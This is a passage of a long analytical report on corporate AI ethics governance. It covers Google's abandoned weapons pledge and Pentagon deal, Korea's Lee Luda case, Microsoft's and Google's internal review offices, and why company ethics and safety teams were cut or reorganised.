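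The 2018 text probably would not have blocked this deal. Google was selling a general-purpose model, and it could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. The surveillance clause would have been harder to satisfy. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance in practice. Because the clause referred to international norms, it might have ruled out such surveillance, which a contract for "any lawful" purpose allows.

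Google did withdraw from one military project in February 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, after advancing in it. The company cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. If the records are right, Google still limited its weapons projects in practice a year after it deleted its published limit. But staff and customers can't rely on that limit, because Google has not told them what it is.

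### Why the second protest failed

More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google confirmed the deal a day later. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May. The Maven petition had roughly 4,000.

One former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that after 2018 Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff did not know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly announced it. Refusing had also become riskier than in 2018, when Google risked a contract worth a few million dollars. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, rejected similar terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

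Turner tried to hold the company to its earlier commitments. Besides the AI Principles, he cited a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. He says the company made that pledge publicly, and Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also signed it. Turner also cited a term of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind that, by Hassabis's account, kept DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. Google had not rewritten these two promises as it had the AI Principles, but Turner could not enforce them.

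Turner drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. Turner also wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and guesses from the contract's weak terms that Dean didn't. Turner left in June, having concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Losing the argument may have colored his account, and he couldn't see what executives said to one another. But the published terms support his main complaint, that the deal contained no binding limits of the kind he had asked for.

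In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, and the researcher Andreas Kirsch left over similar concerns. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article on the BBC's report. By November Liguori had helped force Google to reverse its restrictions on what former staff may say, according to Breese, but the contracts remained.

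### Was the pledge only for show?

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because the people they depend on expect to see them. When those structures would get in the way of daily work, organisations keep the two separate, so adopting the structures changes little. In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman described something similar in American employers' response to civil-rights law. The law left it unclear what employers had to do to comply, so many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules as visible signs of good faith. She called these symbolic structures, though she did not claim that they never had any effect.

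The charge of ethics washing applies this idea to AI companies. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term for cases in which ethics serves a company's reputation without binding the company. In such cases, values pages and principles documents serve as communication, while product plans and release schedules determine what the company builds. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* cautions that publishing principles is not itself ethics washing, and that what matters is whether the company turns them into regular practice.

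By that standard, Google's pledge had some practical effect. Google could easily have kept a promise that had no effect on its business, so deleting it suggests that the pledge had become inconvenient. Perhaps it ruled out contracts that Google wanted, or only gave critics something to quote whenever Google made a defence sale. The drone contest suggests that the pledge did constrain Google, at least on work designed specifically for weapons.

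Critics can also use a promise that a company never meant very seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* replies to sceptics that once a company has made a public vow, campaigners, academics and its own employees can try to hold it to account. But AlgorithmWatch puts the burden of proof on the company, and considers it fair to assume the vow is window-dressing if no governance mechanism backs it.

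The reply is partly right about Google. The 2018 text allowed Turner, many reporters and a US senator to say exactly what the company had abandoned. But the staff won their 2018 protest before the principles existed, and failed to stop Nimbus while the principles were in force. Their success seems to have depended much more on how badly Google needed them and how little it wanted the contract than on having a text to cite.

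In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between organisations that adopt a policy and ignore it and those that carry it out faithfully even though it does little to achieve its purpose. They expected the second problem to spread as outsiders checked more often whether organisations followed their own policies. That problem fits the later years better than simple hypocrisy does, and Google's answer to the BBC is consistent with it. The company may well review every military contract against its principles, but since 2025 those principles have not specifically excluded weapons or surveillance, so a contract can pass an honest review and still permit what the staff feared.

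A weak result does not prove bad faith. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people who work on AI often have genuine ethical commitments, but that their roles and institutions narrow or defer some of their concerns. Something similar happened to Turner's proposal. He reports that experts in military and surveillance law praised it and that Hassabis passed it on, but that nobody with the power to adopt it gave him an answer.

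### Lee Luda and the Korean checklists

In South Korea, a chatbot scandal led to a ruling by a regulator. The start-up Scatter Lab designed its chatbot, Lee Luda, to talk like a 20-year-old student, and more than 750,000 people used it on Facebook Messenger in under a month. In early January 2021, users complained that the chatbot used racist, homophobic and ableist language. After press reports, the Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation, and in April it fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, this was the commission's first sanction of an AI company for indiscriminate processing of personal information.

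The fine came to about 12 US cents per user and did not address the original complaint. People had objected to the chatbot's insults, but the commission enforces a privacy law, so it punished Scatter Lab for how it handled data.

On 31 May the commission published a self-checklist for AI developers and operators, which Koo's *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident* presented as a response to the scandal. Its 16 items and 54 checkpoints cover both legal obligations and recommended practices (Jo, *Personal Information Protection Commission Publishes English Version*). The industry remained responsible for chatbot ethics more broadly. As part of an effort to encourage self-regulation, the science ministry held a forum in June 2022 that reviewed progress on Scatter Lab's own ethics checklist (Cha, *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*).

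It is unclear whether Scatter Lab still uses its checklist, or whether anyone could ever have used it to delay a release. The regulator's checklist has lasted better. The law firm Morrison Foerster still lists it among Korea's AI guidance, next to a privacy-risk model from February 2025, and the regulator added guidelines for generative AI in August 2025. The government has also kept writing general principles. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) makes the familiar complaint about the national principles discussed that August. The privacy checklist is also only guidance, but many of its items restate duties under the Personal Information Protection Act, which apply to Scatter Lab even if it drops its own checklist.

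## Internal review offices at Microsoft and Google

Google had a team reviewing projects against its 2018 principles within months of publishing them. Microsoft had begun similar reviews a year earlier. Both companies' review offices existed before the chatbot race, so both faced its competitive pressure. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI still has its name and main job. Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024, and in 2026 it moved a different responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, the unit that builds its models.

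### From Tay to a permanent office

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter. Its designers expected its conversation to become more natural as it learned from users. Trolls instead taught it racial slurs and conspiracy theories, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

In the same year, Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded a committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, Aether brought together staff with expertise in AI, ethics, law and policy to recommend how Microsoft should develop and release AI. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses", meaning applications risky enough to need a special review before deployment. Aether then set up a committee to carry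 out the reviews.

Aether also helped create the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and Microsoft moved the sensitive-use reviews there. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the office. Its staff worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, which turns Microsoft's six broad principles into steps that product teams must follow. Aether went back to giving advice, mostly about new capabilities that the company has no settled rules for.

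### How much Tay explains

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the most direct evidence that Tay changed anything. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* in 2017, he said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). He said Microsoft had to be accountable for how its AI behaved, and that its designers needed to foresee attacks like the one on Tay.

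Nadella was in a position to know, but he was promoting a book and had good reason to present an embarrassment as a lesson learned. He was talking about design principles and did not say that Tay led Microsoft to found Aether or open an office.

Crampton gives other reasons for the programme in her foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. She writes that people must be able to trust AI before they can benefit from it, and that governance has to keep up with fast-changing technology. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft says its commitment to human rights shaped the work from the outset, and mentions an assessment of AI's effects on human rights that it commissioned in 2018. The foreword does not mention Tay, but we can infer little from its absence, since few companies would bring up a ten-year-old embarrassment there.

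The rules themselves are better evidence. A project counts as a sensitive use if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras that recognise people in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

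Whoever wrote Aether's criteria seems to have been thinking about software that makes decisions about people. The longer version includes credit, housing and immigration status, and someone writing rules mainly to prevent another Tay would probably not have started there, since Tay did not decide who got a loan or a hospital bed. A cautious reviewer might still have flagged Tay for psychological injury, or for its effect on human dignity, which Aether included in its list of rights.

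Some of Microsoft's other work addresses Tay's failures more closely. Its AI Red Team attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, as Nadella said designers should have done, and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. A new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires techniques to stop chatbots from behaving too much like people and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. Tay, which posed as a teenage girl, would have trouble meeting those requirements. But Microsoft links the policy to the growing number of people who ask chatbots for personal advice and emotional support, a trend that began long after Tay.

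Tay probably influenced Microsoft's principles and may have made Aether easier to justify to other executives, but there is little evidence that it caused the review office. The office opened three years later, its rules address different harms, and Microsoft had other reasons to want one, including the need to assure customers in medicine and finance about what they are buying.

### How a case moves through review at Microsoft

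Microsoft teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI when they build a system for a sensitive use, according to Microsoft's entry in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of company disclosures that the OECD publishes. For example, a system that decides which patients get healthcare first is a sensitive use because it could affect a patient's life opportunities. Before the team notifies the office, someone on the team answers a few factual questions about the system, and an internal tool uses the answers to estimate the risk and pick the requirements that apply.

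The office's reviewers work through the case with the engineers, or with the staff who build systems for particular customers. According to the fullest account of the discussion, on Horvitz's website, reviewers with different expertise examine the case closely, compare it with their earlier decisions and write guidance for the product team. In high-stakes cases, Microsoft's central testing teams also try to make the system fail and measure how often it does.

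Who makes the final decision is less clear. According to Horvitz's website, the review may include "potential gating", which suggests that the committee can hold up a product. Microsoft now describes the office's role more gently, as providing "guidance" on high-impact uses. It also says that, before release, central oversight checks that teams have dealt with the risks. Such a check ought to allow somebody to block a release, but Microsoft's description of the sensitive-use programme does not identify who.

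Appeals are similarly vague. When Aether ran the programme, reviewers took new and difficult cases to the full committee. If the committee could not settle a question, it consulted Microsoft's senior leaders, often giving them several options and the trade-offs of each. This process gave product teams no formal right to challenge a decision, although an influential manager could presumably complain to the same leaders. A patient whom the finished system placed at the back of the queue would have no part in the process.

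The process also depends on honest answers at the start. A team with a deadline has a reason to describe its project as low-risk, and the internal tool can only act on what the team enters. Microsoft recently added quality checks to make sure each release gets the right level of assessment. These should help when a team would rather avoid review, but they are a backup to honest answers.

### Microsoft's office in 2026

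The office took more than 450 sensitive-use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, about twice its earlier yearly average. It has taken more than 1,900 since 2019, which leaves about 1,450 for the preceding six years or so, or roughly 230 a year. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous systems. Nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

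A separate process covers generative AI more broadly. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 products and features through it in the same twelve months, or about ten every working day. Reviewers can't have discussed most of these at length, and the automated sorting of cases by risk presumably exists so that they don't have to.

Microsoft describes the programme's structure without giving a headcount for the office. Leaders in each division and "champions" inside the product groups do much of the daily work. They know the products well, but they presumably answer to managers who want to ship them, which makes the network as a whole less independent.

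The office sits below the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. The council meets quarterly to provide oversight, and its members are senior executives from across the business, including engineering and sales. The company's responsible-AI leaders also speak regularly with a board committee. The programme therefore has powerful sponsors, but they also run the company whose products it reviews.

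The office's clearest power is to write rules. It sets specific limits on a list of "restricted uses", which it updates periodically. It also oversees the Responsible AI Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild in the past year. The new version has core requirements for every AI system and extra ones for particular situations, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. For the first time, it also covers Microsoft's use of other companies' AI.

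Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) presents the new design as a way to adapt the rules as capabilities and risks change. This seems sensible, since the original Standard predates ChatGPT by three years, but it also lets Microsoft loosen rules quickly. The criteria for sensitive uses have hardly changed since 2017, which is reassuring.

In 2025 the office added an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams whose work the written rules don't yet cover, such as systems that remember users or operate a computer for them. The office has outlasted the layoffs of 2023 and kept its role through both races so far. But Microsoft cut a separate team, Ethics and Society, during the chatbot race, so the office's survival doesn't mean that the company kept all its responsible-AI work.

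### Google's three tiers

Google's review structure is much more clearly linked to a scandal, because it was created to apply the principles that followed Project Maven. Google announced the structure six months after publishing the principles, as one of several measures to make sure the company lived up to them.

Google's review structure had three levels. The Responsible Innovation team ran daily operations and made the initial assessments. Its members, some of them part-time, included social scientists, ethicists, lawyers and human-rights specialists. Senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including those that affected several products.

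Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* outlines how a case moved between them. The table compares it with the process at Microsoft.

| Step | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Teams must notify the office of a sensitive use | Any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also looked through planned papers and products |
| Analysis | Reviewers study the case and earlier decisions | Reviewers weighed benefits and harms, consulted internal experts and applied precedents |
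| Decision | The office gives guidance; public descriptions don't say who can refuse | Reviewers decided whether to pursue the application, or the council did if several products might be affected |
| Escalation | Under Aether, hard cases went to the full committee and then to senior leaders | The most difficult cases went to the council |
| Follow-up | Teams keep measuring and reducing risks after release | Reviewers recommended tests and changes |

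Google's reviewers had more formal power than Microsoft's, since they could decide that the company should not pursue an application. But they had a weaker way of finding cases, because Google teams could choose whether to ask for advice, while Microsoft teams have to report sensitive projects. Google's reviewers partly made up for this by looking for projects themselves. The outline has no separate step for appeals.

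Google's decision on face recognition is the strongest example of its review process. The company had considered offering a general-purpose service that would let other companies build face recognition into their software, but after a review it decided to hold the service back until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. Reviewers could then use the decision as a precedent in later cases. In a case involving lip-reading software, Google changed the research to make clear how the technology could help people with disabilities and to spell out limits that made misuse less likely.

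Refusals were rare. Google did more than 100 reviews in the first six months, found that most of the projects already fitted the principles, and held something back in only a small number. These counts don't show whether Google's teams were mostly proposing harmless things or the principles were easy to satisfy.

WIRED reported that by 2023 the Responsible Innovation team had about 30 people and did more than 500 reviews that year. That is about 17 reviews per person. The chatbot race had begun and Google fast-tracked some reviews, so the higher number may reflect quicker reviews as well as more demand.

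### The team breaks up in 2024

Jen Gennai, who founded and led the Responsible Innovation team, left Google suddenly in January 2024. Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, a group within its global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The changes led employees to question whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly.

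Google thought the reorganisation would strengthen the work. In a 2024 announcement, *Building for our AI future*, the company said it was investing more in AI testing within trust and safety and moving the responsible-AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google said the changes made responsibility and accountability clearer at every level.

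This view has some merit, because thirty people can't examine everything Google launches. By 2026 the company had a much broader system. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases, as well as central risk reviews and specialist forums for the many products built on those models. In 2025, one of Google's testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in which it tried to make products behave badly. A project is less likely to escape review under this system than under one that relied partly on teams to ask for advice.

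But while testing can show whether a product breaks the company's safety policies, the Responsible Innovation team could also ask whether Google should build the product at all. A face-recognition service might pass every accuracy and security test and still be something Google shouldn't sell. Google says expert reviewers still use the AI Principles to guide launch decisions, so they may still ask that broader question. But Google no longer has a separate office for it, and since February 2025 the principles have been less specific about what the company won't build.

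Google has also created an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, to consider the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. The council makes recommendations to the board and management, but it does not do the daily reviewing that the Responsible Innovation team did.

### Out of DeepMind in 2026

In late August 2026, news emerged that Google was moving another team, of about 90 people, from DeepMind to global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says the transfer is part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September. This AI responsibility team tests whether Google's models could increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. It is a different team from the old Responsible Innovation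 team, despite the similar name.

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the change after seeing the internal email announcing it. According to Shopifreaks' summary, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), staff had told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some had asked to move to research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* mentions similar fears about access, independence and the team's ability to detect threats. Both accounts largely repeat the Journal's reporting, so they add little to the evidence.

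A defender of the move could argue that placing the testers elsewhere in the company might make them more independent. The team had been working inside the unit whose models it tested. DeepMind's leaders want to release models, and a tester who reports to them may hesitate to deliver bad news. For similar reasons, banks keep the people who check risks apart from the traders who take them.

The team's move to global affairs is a problem because that group also runs Google's lobbying and public policy work. A lobbyist who is telling legislators that the company's models are safe will not welcome a test suggesting otherwise. Testers also depend on the people who build the models to tell them what is coming and let them examine it early. If they lose that access, they may be free to object to a release but learn about the problem too late.

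Google's own reasoning from 2024 supports the staff on this point. The company said then that responsibility teams should move to DeepMind to be closer to the models, but in 2026 it moved a responsibility team away from them. Google may have had good reasons for both decisions, since teams do different work and circumstances change, but the later move gave up some of the closeness it had wanted in 2024.

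The move also came at a bad time for DeepMind. On 10 August, Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*, described a unit struggling to keep up. DeepMind changed its leadership the same month, as Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Competition, new management or routine reorganization could explain the transfer, which is too recent to judge by its results. The staff predicted harm to their work, but there is no public example yet of the team missing a danger because of the move.

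### Why Microsoft's office stayed in place

Microsoft's office may be stable partly because the same people have stayed involved. Smith co-founded Aether in 2016 and was still co-leading the Responsible AI Council ten years later, and Crampton moved from Aether to the office she now runs. At Google, the Responsible Innovation team lost its founder and most of its staff within weeks. This explanation is a little circular, because people are also more likely to stay in an office their company values.

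The office also helps Microsoft make sales. Many of its cases come from customers who want systems built for them. Microsoft has certified products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It also analysed more than 100 existing and proposed laws while rebuilding its own Standard. If Microsoft closed the office, others in the company would have to do much of this work. But Google also sells to cautious customers and faces many of the same laws, so commercial usefulness can't be the whole explanation.

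Microsoft also made its big organisational change earlier than Google. In 2019, before the chatbot race began, it moved sensitive-use reviews from a committee to a permanent office. Google was reorganising during the race, after merging its two main AI laboratories in 2023. When a company rearranges the teams that build its models, it has to decide again where to put the reviewers.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has long handled some of the company's public policy work alongside its reviews. Google's 2026 transfer raised concern because it puts safety staff near people who lobby for the company, but if this compromises reviewers, Microsoft's have been exposed to it for years. Closeness to lobbyists is therefore a less convincing way to distinguish the companies than whether reviewers can still get information from product teams and deliver unwelcome conclusions. Organisation charts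 don't show whether they can.

Google's office had the clearer origin in a scandal but was the one that broke up, which is some evidence against the view that scandals produce lasting safety institutions. Two companies are too few to establish a general rule. A possible explanation is that an office founded to calm a protest loses part of its purpose when the protest ends, unlike an office that has new customer problems to handle every week.

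### What the reviewers have stopped

According to Horvitz's website, sensitive-use reviews led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* likewise reports Microsoft's claim that it declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. These claims come from the company and one of its senior scientists, but they are plausible. Turning down a customer costs Microsoft revenue, though much less than cancelling a product would.

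The face-recognition service is the best public example of internal review affecting a decision at Google. The company withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest two years after its Responsible Innovation team broke up, which suggests that some form of review could still affect a decision without that team.

All of these cases involve a particular customer, a contest or a service that Google had not yet put on sale. There is no public record of either office stopping a major product that its company was ready to launch. The closest examples at Microsoft are two studies in which Aether's experts examined early versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's model GPT-4, months before their general release. The experts identified possible harms and recommended safeguards and further research. Both products were still released, though the advice may well have made them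 safer.

The public record probably leaves out some refusals, because a company might keep a cancelled launch secret to protect its plans or a customer's privacy. Microsoft already breaks down its sensitive-use cases by technology and type of customer. It could fill part of this gap, without embarrassing anybody, by also publishing how many of the 1,900 cases ended in a refusal. Outsiders would then have a much better idea of whether the office can say no.

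## Ethics and safety teams, and why they are cut or reorganised

Microsoft has a rule that sends sensitive projects to its reviewers, but most people who work on AI ethics inside a company have no such rule. They belong to a team that studies the company's products for ways they could hurt people, then tries to persuade the engineers responsible for those products to change them. Companies call these teams responsible AI, fairness, integrity or trust and safety, and developers of the most advanced models usually call them safety teams.

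Setting up an ethics or safety team takes no power away from anyone else in the company, so the company can do it quickly after a scandal and later close the team without affecting any product.

### Finding a problem and getting it fixed

Two studies describe ethics work at technology companies through interviews with staff. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four others worked in machine learning without an ethics role. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on responsible AI at eight companies, five of them with at least 80,000 employees. Those interviews took place between February and July 2023, when technology companies were racing to release chatbots and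 laying off many staff.

Suppose a researcher on one of these teams suspects that a post-ranking model serves speakers of one language badly. She first needs access to the model. Its owners may have documented it poorly, and they have little reason to take the time to explain it to her. One of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had to write programs to scrape a product's output, because the product team didn't give the auditors access to a version that behaved as it did for users.

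Next she measures the problem, a step over which her team has some control. At one company, the ethics team built a fairness measure into the platform that engineers use to compare versions of a product, so anyone running a test would see the fairness result beside the business results. But the engineers did not have to act on it.

An ethics team member who finds a problem can't order the fix herself. It takes engineers' time, which the product manager allocates, and may delay a launch that senior executives have already scheduled. An applied scientist whose team joined a high-priority project three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, so the team's lack of authority wasn't simply a sign of an immature programme.

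Ali and colleagues found that the metrics used to judge product teams make it easy to refuse ethics interventions. One interviewee, a former intern at a company that earned its money from user engagement, said his team had to prove that leaving harmful material alone would lose the company more money than slowing its spread. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, while the product team could show its gains every quarter.

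Ethics staff adapt by presenting their concerns as product improvements or legal requirements. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offers to help them make a better product. A participant in the later study said that a single lawyer who calls a change a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. These tactics work, but they leave out problems that break no law and affect few customers. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because it was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main targets. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software term "minimum viable product", which means the most basic version a company can release.

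Somebody has to weigh fairness against cost and usefulness, and several of the ethics staff thought the product manager should do it. They saw their own job as supplying accurate information. This division of labour is reasonable if product managers' bosses also judge them on the harm their products cause, but according to both studies, the bosses mostly judged them on launches and growth.

Neither study can show how often product teams follow the advice, because the interviewees chose to take part and nearly all the testimony comes from the people who give the advice. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or warnings from company lawyers. The wider literature has the same limits. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Ali and colleagues did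 get some evidence from the product side. They asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics teams, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their company.

### What staff lose in a reorganisation

Ethics workers without formal authority depend on knowing whom to ask. One told Ali and colleagues that before presenting his results, he would find out which members of the product team had the most influence and make sure they attended. Such knowledge takes months to acquire and is much less useful after a reorganisation.

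Software companies reorganise often. They value flexibility and tend to treat their own structure as one more thing to adjust. One former intern had three bosses in a three-month internship and found it hard to learn what earlier staff had tried. A reorganisation can therefore weaken an ethics team even if everyone keeps their job. Companies that merge teams often say the work will continue, which may be true even if the merger has harmed it.

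The informality of the work also puts individuals at risk. If no procedure requires a product to be stopped, an employee has to ask, usually against the wishes of more senior people. One interviewee, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and then have to become a whistleblower with nothing to protect him. Ali and colleagues found that this pressure fell particularly hard on staff from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. Many of their interviewees cited Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru as a warning.

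### Extra power during a crisis

The interviews also give some of the best evidence that scandals change practice. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams had more control over product decisions than usual when an AI problem was damaging the company's reputation or visibly hurting many people. Product managers who had argued over every change suddenly wanted help. One participant said that at these times the team could be "more heavy-handed" in fixing a model.

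The extra power was temporary, but some of what staff built with it lasted. An engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for use during elections and public unrest, and it grew into a broader project that continued in calmer times. Teams knew about this pattern and used well-handled emergencies to argue for more staff.

Emergencies also produced poor fixes. Before public demonstrations of some important new products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke other systems. Another participant thought that product teams would choose a superficial fix nine times out of ten if ethics staff were not involved. People inside a company already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after its generative AI product came out, but the company had not made fixing them a priority. A scandal can sometimes give staff who warned of a problem the authority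 they lacked, but they have only a short time to turn it into something permanent, such as a required test.

### Four teams at companies under criticism

Twitter, Meta, Microsoft and Google all had prominent ethics teams by 2021. They had different origins, and only some began with an incident.

| Team | Beginnings | Known size | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Expanded from early 2021 | Small | Twitter laid off almost the whole team in November 2022 | The company was losing more than $4 million a day |
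| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 | No firm figure | Meta split it up in November 2023 | Members would keep supporting responsible AI from other teams |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Late 2010s | 30 in 2020, later about 7 | Microsoft laid off the last members in March 2023 | More people were doing this work elsewhere in the company |
| Google, Ethical AI | 2017 | No firm figure | Google put it inside a larger group in February 2021 | One leader would bring scattered teams together |

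Twitter's team has the clearest connection to a product failure. In September 2020 users noticed that Twitter's software for cropping photo previews often seemed to choose a white face over a Black one. Twitter apologised, and in February 2021 it hired Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had worked on auditing algorithms, to lead its ethics team. In May the company published its own tests, which found a modest preference for white faces and a larger one for women. It also stopped cropping most pictures automatically in its phone app. That summer it offered prizes to outsiders who could find further biases in the cropping software.

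This is close to what a defender of scandals would hope for. The team investigated the original complaint and published results that embarrassed its employer, and the company changed the product. The team also examined whether Twitter's algorithm amplified some political parties more than others, a question nobody had raised in the cropping affair. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and a week later the company dismissed about half its staff, including nearly everyone on Chowdhury's team.

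Meta's Responsible AI team came out of broader criticism of the company, then called Facebook. In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political purposes. Facebook began to put more effort into studying the social effects of its algorithms, and formed the team in 2019. The team's work was only loosely related to the scandal, which mainly concerned access to personal data, while the team became best known for work on fairness. In 2023 Meta moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure.

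Microsoft does not seem to have created its Ethics and Society team in response to a particular incident. The team, which included engineers, designers and philosophers, turned general rules into decisions about particular products. According to Windows Central's *Backlash erupts as Microsoft cuts AI ethics staff* (2023), which drew on reporting by the newsletter Platformer, a former member said that people would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and not know how they applied. The team explained the principles to designers and wrote rules where none existed. Microsoft cut the team but kept the Office of Responsible AI.

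At Google the scandal was about the ethics team itself. Gebru said in December 2020 that the company had fired her by email. Google said it had accepted her resignation after a conflict over a research paper critical of its technology. Executives had wanted her to retract the paper or publish it without the names of Google staff. Members of her team protested publicly, and a group of Google's AI researchers sent management demands for new policies and leaders. In January 2021 Google locked the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, out of its network.

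On 18 February 2021 Google put the Ethical AI team and several other fairness groups under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. A person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg that the executive whom staff blamed for dismissing Gebru would no longer oversee them. Croak said she wanted researchers to discuss their disagreements more diplomatically. On 19 February Google fired Mitchell, accusing her of breaking its rules on confidential files. That May the company announced plans to double its responsible AI staff to about 200.

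This scandal did produce a bigger organisation, and the link is unusually direct. But it had begun as a dispute over whether Google's researchers could criticise the company's technology, and Gebru and Mitchell, who had led the critical work, were gone. Hiring a hundred more researchers would not restore the freedom they had wanted. The new group also reported to Jeff Dean, who had publicly defended the company's account of Gebru's departure. In 2024, Google moved its research division's responsible-AI teams to DeepMind in a reorganisation that also broke up its Responsible Innovation team.

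### Layoffs, new owners and the race

Comparing these cuts with what happened to other staff at the same companies suggests that the AI race explains some of them much better than others. Journalists often attributed them all to companies dropping ethics to win that race.

Twitter laid off nearly all of its ethics team while its new owner, Elon Musk, was cutting costs throughout the company. The rush to release chatbots explains these layoffs poorly, because Twitter had no chatbot to release and ChatGPT did not appear until weeks later. The cuts were also selective. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, said that they affected about 15% of his department, compared with about 50% of the company. Twitter needed content moderators to keep its advertisers and comply with the law, but the ethics team had no comparable daily task. Musk's management seems to have judged these jobs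 by whether the service could run without them the following week.

The evidence for competitive pressure is strongest at Microsoft. In October 2022, the company reorganised its Ethics and Society team, moving most members elsewhere and leaving about seven. In a meeting with the team, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, said that the chief executive and chief technology officer were putting "very, very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Team members asked him to reconsider, and he declined. Windows Central quotes these remarks from audio that Platformer had obtained, so the evidence does not depend on a former employee's memory. Montgomery also said the company would not eliminate the team, but it did five months later.

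Those last dismissals were part of a round of 10,000 job cuts, less than 5% of Microsoft's workforce. If about seven of the team's original 30 members lost their jobs, the team's rate was roughly 23%, nearly five times the company's. But the team was so small that the figure would have nearly halved if three more people had kept their jobs. The comparison also leaves out staff hired elsewhere in Microsoft. The company said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and the office's later growth makes this believable.

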